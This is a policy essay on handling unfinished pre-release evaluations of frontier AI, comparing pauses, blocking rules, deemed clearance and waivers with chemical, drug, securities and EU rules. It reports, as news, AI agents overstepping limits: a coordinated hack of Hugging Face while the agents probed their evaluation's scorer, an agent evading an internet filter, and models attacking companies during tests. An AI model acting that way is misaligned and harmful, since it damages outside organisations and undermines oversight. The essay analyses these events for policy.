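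Section 5 of the amended Act forbids production until the EPA has made a determination. If the agency misses its deadline, it must still complete the review, and it must refund the company's fee unless it certifies that the company withheld required information or unduly delayed the process. When the EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation, it must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk, and the company can produce it only within those limits. The AI proposals above seem to have no equivalent.

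The change made reviews more complete but did not get them done on time. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for new chemicals and partly blamed poor workforce planning. Evidently, either the refund was too weak an incentive or the agency did not have enough staff.

The FDA also works under a blocking rule, so a drug stays off the market if the agency misses its target date for finishing the review. The agency meets most of these dates. Drug companies pay fees that fund a large part of the review staff. The agency checks that an application is complete enough before reviewing it, and it can move the target date by three months if the company sends major new material during the review. A blocking rule therefore need not cause long overruns if someone funds enough reviewers.

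The FDA uses deemed clearance for the earlier step of testing a drug on people. A company can begin a trial 30 days after submitting its plan unless the agency puts the trial on hold. Trials usually expose far fewer people than general sale does, doctors watch the patients, and the company can stop the trial if something goes wrong.

The rules for share offerings are the most permissive. Section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 lets a company's registration statement, the document that describes the offering, take effect 20 days after filing. Companies normally add a clause that postpones this until the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) finish their review. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, most of the staff were away, and the SEC told companies they could leave the clause out and let the 20 days run. Navan, a business travel company, went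 public this way at the end of October.

The SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know, not whether the shares are a good buy. If the document is false, investors can sue for their losses and the SEC can suspend the offering. Those remedies work reasonably well for lost money, but they would do little for people harmed by a weapon that a model helped someone build. The comparison therefore supports deemed clearance for AI only where the possible harm is limited or reversible.

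### The case for blocking release

Supporters of a blocking rule first argue that some releases cause harm nobody can undo, such as when a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. Opponents can reply that developers keep control of most leading models after release and could therefore withdraw them. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a user who obtained working instructions for a weapon on the first day would still have them after the developer withdrew the model.

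Supporters also point out that an unfinished test does not show that a model is safe. It does not show that the model is dangerous either, and the developer usually has its own results, but those can be wrong in the developer's favor. AISI's test of Opus 5 cast doubt on Anthropic's own view of the model's cyber capabilities, and might not have done so if it had ended early.

The remaining premise is that the developer is best placed to get the evaluation finished, so it should bear the consequences of a delay. This is right when the developer chose a short testing window or limited the evaluator's requests. Holding the developer responsible is unfair when the government is slow, and blocking release may achieve nothing when no suitable test exists. Even then, the developer can sometimes pay for a test to be built. For example, the cybersecurity benchmark EquiStamp was asked to build is expensive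 for an evaluator but affordable for a company that trains leading models.

### The case for deemed clearance

The argument for deemed clearance starts from the harms of delay, which can include reduced safety. Defenders can use a model like Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but not while its release is on hold for review. The reply is that defenders do not need a general release for this, and a blocking rule could still allow a limited one, as with Mythos.

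Its supporters also expect a firm deadline to make the government work faster. A deadline may do this if the agency has staff it can move to the review. Otherwise, the deadline passes and the public bears the risk, while the agency loses very little. The old chemicals law had such a deadline, but it did not lead to a determination for most new chemicals. Funding reviewers, as at the FDA, addresses the delay more directly.

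A more serious worry is that a government could use an endless review as an undeclared ban on a company it disliked. Under a blocking rule, an official could hold up a model without giving any reason that the company could challenge. In August 2026, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators questioned the Trump administration about what Warner's office called its "unpredictable oversight" of leading models and its opaque standards for judging their risk (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The senators belonged to the opposition, but the June export directive against Anthropic's models gave companies reason to share their concern.

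To reduce this danger without letting an untested model through, lawmakers can require written reasons for each delay and let a developer ask a court to order a decision by a set date. Courts take time, so a developer with a good case could still lose months. But deemed clearance is also open to political abuse, because an agency could help a favoured company by letting the review deadline pass, without any official having to sign an approval.

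Finally, supporters can argue that clearance need not be permanent because the government could still act after release, though it might lack the evidence to do so. Deemed clearance would be safer if the evaluator had to finish the evaluation after release and the developer had to keep providing access until it was done.

These arguments support different defaults for different kinds of release, as the FDA has for trials and sales. A block makes most sense before a developer publishes weights. Deemed clearance is easier to accept before a limited release to vetted partners, provided the clock stops whenever the developer withholds information or access. Lawmakers would have to define "limited release" tightly, because a developer could otherwise classify several thousand paying customers as partners.

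## Delaying release or pausing training

A developer with an unfinished evaluation can wait for the result and, in the meantime, delay the release, stop its own staff from using the model, or pause training. It can do any one of these without the others. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic used all three kinds of pause in 2026, mostly for reasons other than an unfinished evaluation.

### What each pause prevents and costs

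Delaying release prevents customers and the public from misusing the model. This matters most when release would mean publishing the weights. During the delay, however, the developer's staff can still use the model, agents running on it can still act in tests, and a thief can still steal the weights. The company also loses revenue, and customers go without the new model, including those who would use it to fix their own software. The delay is easy to end, since the developer can release the model the day the evaluation finishes.

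Pausing internal deployment stops the developer's own staff and systems from using the model, or limits access to a few of them. This guards against harm from a model running inside the company, where it may have access to source code, passwords and the software that monitors it. It also prevents an untested model from being used to build its successor, which is the purpose of a 14-day wait that Anthropic plans to try. During the pause, the weights can still leak, and evaluators still have to run the model to test it.

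The main drawback is slower research. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup. A company that keeps its best model from its researchers gives up part of that help.

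The effect of pausing training depends on the stage. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, it attempts tasks, often using tools such as a web browser, and receives a reward for success. Pausing pretraining delays a more capable model, so nobody can steal it, misuse it or lose control of it in the meantime. Pausing reinforcement learning also prevents harmful actions during training. On 20 September, for example, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported that month.

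Neither kind of training pause affects models that already exist. Anthropic's delay of pretraining in November left its current models on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A developer that pauses training loses time against its rivals, and its expensive hardware stands idle unless the developer finds another use for it.

Pausing training can also make an evaluation more useful. If the developer keeps training a model while outsiders test it, the results apply to a version the developer will never release. AISI's tests of Opus 5, for instance, used an earlier version of the model. Pausing training for three weeks gives the evaluator a fixed version to test, and the developer can use the hardware for other work in the meantime.

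### Whether delaying release is enough

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because by then the company is already using the model on its own code and research. A model with dangerous tendencies can therefore do damage before its public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Hobbhahn and colleagues at Apollo warned that a company could use its most capable systems internally for a long time with little outside oversight.

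The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tests this argument because it began inside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, which it had meant to keep isolated. METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers.

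The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

Delaying release would not have prevented any of this. Pausing internal deployment or training might not have helped either, because evaluators would still have run the agents. The remedy was a secure test environment with someone watching it. Delaying release can even increase this kind of danger, because a developer that waits for a longer cyber evaluation runs the model more often.

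KTVU lists similar incidents at Google and Meta. Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, and Meta's Muse attacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access. Along with Anthropic's three incidents, these are strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders well before its release.

Hobbhahn's argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants a model's help with a weapon needs access to the model, and normally gets it through release. If the unfinished test measures whether the model would help a novice build a biological weapon, delaying release removes most of the risk, provided that the weights are secure and the developer controls which employees can use the model without safeguards. Delaying release does little if the test measures whether the model would sabotage its developer's monitoring, and in that case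 the developer should limit internal use first.

### The pauses of 2026

The two companies paused different activities for different reasons.

| Pause | What stopped | Reason | End, or condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Concern about rogue agents after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks for the first; the large run resumed on 28 August |
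| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Claude's attacks on real organisations | Ended after several weeks |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent evaded internet controls | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, reported on 28 September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No public date |
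| Anthropic, announced on 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | When the classifiers improve |
| Anthropic, announced on 30 November | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Testing continued, and monitoring needed strengthening | No public date |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | A higher standard for security and alignment | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied |

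OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, Axios reported. The pause covered reinforcement learning that prepares the latest models for deployment, not all training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the larger run went ahead on 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed its own summer pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal such a step. Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This condition is more definite than most in the table, though it applied to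 the staff reassignments rather than the training pause.

OpenAI's pause in late September was broader because it covered evaluation as well as training. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. A pause that includes evaluation may be right when the tests themselves are dangerous, but it cannot help a developer finish an overdue evaluation.

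OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after an unfavourable test result. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. Work on later models continued. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, discusses a measurement that OpenAI had published by November for a GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

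Press accounts of Anthropic's November announcements confused a delay in training with a pause on release. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out the company's voluntary steps, including a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the programs that detect and block harmful requests. Yet Johnson opens by describing the six weeks as a delay in releasing the latest model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to release in its headline, but its text gives six weeks as the delay in training.

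*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN's account in Scripps News, both distinguish the decision to pause releases from the decision about when to start pretraining. The release pause lasts until the classifiers are good enough, with no six-week limit. January is the earliest Anthropic would start pretraining its next model, which would still need further training and testing before release.

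Anthropic was using the pretraining delay to secure its model weights and improve alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay cannot have been a response to an unfinished test of the model, since the model did not exist yet, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

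Of these pauses, only the delay in full internal deployment was clearly a response to unfinished testing, and it was also partly a response to weak controls. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic limited the model's use "while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls". The other pauses followed incidents, bad results or inadequate safeguards. No company in these cases held back a release solely because an outside evaluator needed more time. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July and released Opus 5 the next day.

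Outsiders also have trouble checking that a pause is real. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public.

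Evaluators working inside the company could settle the question if they could see how it used its computers. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the AI companies have not provided all the access that phrase implies, partly to protect their intellectual property.

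### The argument for waiting

The argument for pausing assumes that the missing result could change what the developer does. If the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the test found, it gains little by waiting. It can check this in advance by writing down what it would do after a good, bad or inconclusive result. If it would do the same thing in all three cases, it should ask why it promised to run the test.

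The next premise is that going ahead would cause harm before the evaluation result arrived, or harm that nobody could undo. It is much stronger for published weights than for a limited release to vetted partners.

The argument also assumes that waiting will produce an answer. If the test is inconclusive or nobody can run it, critics can fairly object that the pause may never end. The problem may get worse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects today's methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models become more aware of being tested, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

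A developer can meet this objection by setting, at the start of a pause, the condition for ending it. Anthropic's promise to extend its pretraining delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January leaves the judgement entirely to Anthropic. It could resume too early under commercial pressure, or find a new reason to wait each month. A developer would do better to specify the result or safeguard it needs, who decides whether that has been achieved, and a date for a public decision. If the test has still not produced an answer by that date, the developer would have to replace the test or choose another option, such as restricting the model.

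Finally, the harm that the pause is likely to prevent must exceed its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the finished test reveals a serious danger, *H* the harm that the developer could then prevent, *C* the cost of each week of delay and *t* the number of weeks. The pause is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C* × *t*.

Suppose a delay costs $100 million a week and the test needs three more weeks, so waiting costs $300 million. If the danger would cause $50 billion of harm, waiting is worth the cost when the test has more than a 0.6% chance of finding it. These numbers are invented, and in practice the probability is the hardest to estimate because the test is unfinished. Even a developer that reasons well may decide badly, because it bears much of the cost of delay while other people would bear most of the harm.

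Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the model. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers cured only a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a long pause would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. The objection is weaker for a short pause. Existing models stay available, so patients and scientists only go without the new model's improvements for a few weeks. Amodei concludes in the same essay that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

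Investors do not seem to have thought the November delay was very costly. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day, according to WPXI. But one day's share price is weak evidence, especially as Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

### Rivals that do not wait

The most common objection to delaying or pausing is that rivals will continue. If one company delays its model and another releases one just as dangerous, the public is still harmed, and the more careful company loses customers and influence. Anthropic acted on this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over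 a competitor.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that description, Anthropic probably lacked the kind of lead that would have obliged it to delay under its policy, so the delay appears to have been voluntary. That makes it a weaker assurance than the old pledge, because Anthropic could choose not to pause next time.

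Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's position with rough numbers. The example assumes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company leads and a 60% chance if a less careful one does. If the careful company stops for good and a less careful one takes the lead, the chance falls by 20 percentage points.

With the same numbers, a short delay can be the better choice. A six-week pause might create a 10% chance that the company loses its lead, but raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 83% if it keeps the lead. The overall chance of a good outcome would then be 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 60%, or 80.7%, slightly better than the 80% without a pause. The argument against stopping permanently can therefore still allow a three-week wait for a test. But the argument also depends on the company being more careful than its rivals, which most companies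 probably believe of themselves.

The objection from competition is also weaker when the unfinished test concerns a flaw in one particular model. If a company suspects that its model would attack other organisations' computers, delaying the release prevents those attacks, whatever its rivals release. Competition removes this benefit only if another available model would do the same damage.

Competition with China also limits how long developers can delay. Amodei calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up between about a ninth and a quarter of that lead, which is tolerable once but not four times a year. Part of the lead may also depend on security, since a rival could catch up by stealing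 the weights. Anthropic is using part of the delay to work on preventing such theft.

In his commentary on the essay, thezvi considers concern about China legitimate but thinks Amodei overstates it. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant countries and companies joined. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic concludes that it cannot build AI safely, but doesn't explain how the company would find that out. Evaluations are one of the main ways to find out, so the promise is weaker if the company goes ahead without finishing them.

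### Pausing together

If all the leading companies paused at once, none would fall behind the others. *Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for this. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, which pause related work too. They resume after they have studied the danger and taken adequate precautions.

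Only a failed evaluation triggers the scheme, so an unfinished one would not. The companies could agree to treat an unfinished test as a failure, but then one slow evaluator could stop the whole industry, and a company that was behind might have little reason to finish its own tests quickly. They could avoid this with a narrower agreement, in which each company promises to hold back only its own model until an agreed test is complete. Companies that had finished their tests could still release, but none could gain an advantage by skipping the test.

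Either agreement could break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they sell. Safety concerns are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe structures.

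An agreement on testing standards would be more likely to survive an antitrust challenge than an agreement to stop training, because courts often weigh a standard's benefits against the damage to competition. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, although private parties can still sue even if the answer is favourable. The legally safest course is for each company to decide alone and publish its reasons. This is roughly what Amodei means by a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company puts pressure on the rest. Deciding alone avoids an illegal agreement, but it leaves every company free to go ahead with training or release.

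A law would solve both problems within one country, since companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other. Mathur writes that Amodei's proposals would let regulators block commercial releases, internal deployment and training where they judged the risks unacceptable. Amodei also suggests blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted by WPXI), and he prefers this to limiting computing power.

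Under the first of these two standards, an unfinished evaluation would help the developer, as it would under the Senate proposal that Thune is negotiating. If the second standard requires developers to show that their safeguards have improved, an unfinished evaluation would count against them, so they would have a reason to start testing early. The law would still not apply to foreign developers unless they wanted to sell in that country. Amodei and Pachocki have both called for international coordination, Pachocki in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

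### Pachocki's shared thresholds

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that all AI developers agree to stop at set limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal.

The main measure would be perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% scores about 0.69.

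GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal. A model at about 0.76 began producing important new results in mathematics after an upgrade. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Developers cannot test for an ability that nobody has thought of, but Pachocki's limit would stop training before such an ability could appear.

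A developer can measure a model's perplexity during pretraining, without hiring biologists or letting the model attack a network, so a perplexity score could trigger a pause even if every test of dangerous capabilities was unfinished. The pause would end when the developer reached the milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

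But he has set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, and the milestone is still vague. Companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI measured its own score on a fixed sample of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so a rival could not simply repeat the test. To compare companies, an outside body would need a common private sample and a way to adjust for the differences in tokens.

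A more basic weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the progress came from later stages of training. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous model through reinforcement learning, which is presumably why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

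Competition law is a difficulty here too, since rivals would be agreeing to limit what they develop. Altman has linked the idea to the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to establish safety standards. Government involvement might make the arrangement easier to defend, but a voluntary accord does not exempt companies from the Sherman Act. Congress could remove that obstacle by writing a limit into law or granting an exemption. It would then have to decide how low a score is too low, and thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

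## Going ahead under a waiver

A developer that does not want to wait for an unfinished evaluation can ask for a waiver, which is permission to deploy without it. Someone with authority over the rule grants the waiver for a particular model or company, usually with conditions, such as finishing the test within two months.

### Waivers and similar arrangements

People often use "waiver" for several other arrangements that let a company act before an evaluation is complete. An extension moves a deadline but keeps the duty. A standing exemption excludes a whole category from the rule in advance, so nobody has to grant anything. With a conditional approval, the regulator has examined the product and accepts it for now, provided the company supplies the missing data later. Deemed clearance lets the developer proceed because the reviewer missed a deadline.

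| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The regulator, or whoever made the rule | Reasons for going without the evaluation, plus other evidence of safety | Until a set date, if the terms include one |
| Extension of time | The regulator | Reasons for the delay | Usually days or weeks |
| Standing exemption | The rule's authors, in advance; the developer often judges whether it qualifies | Evidence that the model belongs to the exempt category | As long as it belongs there |
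| Conditional approval | The regulator | Incomplete data about the product | Until the missing data arrive, which can take years |
| Deemed clearance | Nobody | None | Usually for good |

A waiver may or may not require the company to supply the missing evaluation result later, depending on its terms. An extension or a conditional approval does require this, while a standing exemption or deemed clearance usually requires nothing more from the company.

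### The two exceptions in the EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice contains the most detailed current rules on releasing a leading AI model without an outside evaluation. Developers that sign the Code promise to have both their own teams and qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes two exceptions to the outside evaluation, but in both cases the developer must still assess the model's risks itself.

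The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must meet three conditions for each risk. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This standing exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model better than a new flagship, which a company normally releases because it scores higher.

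A reference model can qualify without having had an outside evaluation. It qualifies if the developer completed the Code's full risk assessment and sent the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, provided the developer knows the model well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

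The second exception applies when the developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The appendix does not require the developer to notify the AI Office at this point. Elsewhere, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a developer that wants time for both the search and the evaluation should start at least eight weeks before release.

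A developer that finds no outside evaluator must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code already requires a safety margin in that decision. Suppose a developer considers a model unacceptable if it can complete 50% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory task, and normally leaves a margin of 5 percentage points. A model that scores 40% in the developer's own test would pass. If the developer widens the margin to 15 points because no outsider has checked the result, the same model fails, and the developer has to add safeguards or hold it back.

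These numbers are invented, and the Code does not specify how much wider the margin should be, so a developer could add only half a point and claim to have considered it. When AISI tested Opus 5, it found cyber capabilities that Anthropic's own benchmarks had not shown, which suggests that the adjustment should sometimes be large.

A developer can use either exception without anyone's approval. It explains why it met the conditions in its report to the AI Office, which is due by the time of release. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model, including any part that outside evaluators played in the decision, but it can leave out the explanation for having no evaluator. The AI Office might therefore not learn how hard the developer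 looked for one until three weeks after the release.

The second exception also fits only one common reason for an unfinished evaluation, which is that the developer found no evaluator. It doesn't cover a developer whose evaluator started and ran out of time, so a company that appoints a slow evaluator in good faith is worse off under the Code than one that finds nobody. The Code reasonably requires evaluators to have relevant expertise and secure systems, but a developer that wants to avoid outside testing could apply those standards so strictly that every candidate fails.

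If neither situation applies, the developer would have to either wait or depart from the Code. Departing from the Code does not automatically violate the AI Act, because the Act allows developers to show compliance by other adequate means.

### What critics and industry wanted instead

The exceptions were a compromise. The first draft of the Code would have required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. By March 2025, when the third draft was under discussion, outside testing had become one of the most disputed parts of the text.

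In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to letting companies write and grade their own exams, and pointed out that EU law already requires independent checks on syringes and boilers. They also argued that a firm requirement would bring new evaluators into the market, because evaluators would know that developers had to hire someone. An easy exemption would discourage this growth, because developers that could release without an outside test whenever evaluators were scarce would have less reason to pay for the training and equipment that would end the shortage.

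Industry wanted outside assessment to be optional. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that few experts could do the work, and that the science was too young to show whether outside tests were valid. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. A large company with good internal experts would never meet the second condition, so the Code would not have encouraged it to hire an outside assessor.

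The final text is closer to what Soder and Oueslati wanted. It makes outside evaluation the default, and its 20 business days match the four-week search they proposed. But the Code gives the public call only as an example of an adequate search, and it adds the exemption for similar models. The industry's point that evaluators are scarce was fair in 2025 and still is, as EquiStamp's difficulty in building a harder cyber test shows. This scarcity is a better reason for a temporary waiver while evaluators build capacity than for making outside tests permanently optional.

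### Article 46 and the postponed high-risk rules

Article 46 of the AI Act creates a waiver in the strict sense, but for a different group of products: AI systems whose uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or controlling access to essential services. Their makers must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling them. National authorities may allow a specific system onto the market before its assessment is complete, but not to meet a launch date. The European Commission's *Recital 130* page explains that the reasons must be exceptional ones of public security, the protection of life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industry and infrastructure.

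The authority grants the permission on request and for a limited period, while the assessment continues. It must first conclude that the system meets the Act's safety requirements, so the waiver excuses only the formal procedure. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 days, the permission stands.

In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. This remedy works for a list of suspects' faces, but it would not help if a model had already explained to someone how to make a pathogen more infectious.

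Article 46 has had little practical effect so far because the duties it would waive do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. The rules for uses such as recruitment will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products such as toys will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The postponement is in effect a waiver for a whole class of systems. Legislators granted it because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures needed to assess them. They did not base the decision on evidence that any particular system was safe, and it benefits careless companies as much as careful ones.

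Some products will also remain exempt after the new deadlines. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without further assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that expects to fail an assessment in December 2027 therefore has a good reason to launch in November. A similar clause for frontier models would lead developers to rush out releases just before a testing law took effect.

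The regulation does not change developers' duties for general-purpose models, so the developer of a leading model must still evaluate it under Article 55, even if few evaluators are available.

### Unaudited accounts after Arthur Andersen

In March 2002 the American government announced criminal charges against Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, for destroying documents about its client Enron. Andersen audited many of the public companies that had to file audited accounts within weeks. Some of these companies could no longer get an audit from the firm or no longer wanted one.

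The SEC's *Requirements for Arthur Andersen LLP Auditing Clients* (2002), issued within days, still required an affected company to file on time but let it file unaudited accounts. The company generally had 60 days to replace them with accounts audited by another firm, and had to explain any material changes between the two versions. For example, a company whose financial year ended on 31 December 2001 had to file by 1 April 2002 and supply the audited accounts by 31 May.

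The company had to tell investors that the accounts were unaudited, in a prominent statement on the cover page and again just before the accounts, and explain when and how it would provide the audited version. If it was selling securities under a standing registration and missed the deadline for the audit, it had to stop selling them until it had filed the audited accounts and the SEC had cleared the update. The relief did not change the company's legal liability for its filings.

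The SEC also excluded the riskiest applicants. Companies registering shares for the first time still needed audited accounts, because investors had no earlier audits to go by. Blank-check companies, which raise money without a specific business plan, could not use the relief either.

A company also could not use the relief to replace an audit that Andersen had signed by 14 March. This stopped companies from seeking a better opinion from another auditor, and a waiver for AI evaluations would need a similar rule. Without one, a developer that received a bad result could dismiss the evaluator, claim that it had no finished evaluation, and release the model while a new evaluator started over.

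The SEC described the relief as procedural, finite and intended only for problems of timing. After a jury convicted Andersen in June, it again called the relief procedural and finite. Most of the temporary rules ended on 31 December 2002.

There is no known count of how many companies used the relief or missed the 60-day deadline, so the case is better evidence about how to write a waiver than about how companies behave under one. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Four other large firms could take over the audits using methods every accountant knew, whereas a developer that loses its evaluator may find that nobody else has the test. A company can also correct wrong accounts after 60 days, even if some investors have lost money by then.

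### Pesticides with data outstanding

American pesticide law has a more permanent arrangement. Under section 3(c)(7) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the EPA can grant a conditional registration, which lets a company sell a pesticide while some required data are still missing. The EPA can do this for a pesticide much like one already on sale, a new use of an existing product, or a pesticide with a new active ingredient. In the last case, the company must have had too little time to produce newly required data, and the EPA must find that using the pesticide in the meantime will not cause unreasonable harm and is in the public interest.

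Companies typically get one to four years to supply the data, and the EPA can cancel the registration if they don't. The Government Accountability Office's *Pesticides* (2013) reported that the EPA's database listed 11,205 of 16,156 active registrations, or 69%, as conditional. An environmental group had calculated from EPA data that more than 3,200 registrations had been conditional for 15 years and 2,100 for 20 years.

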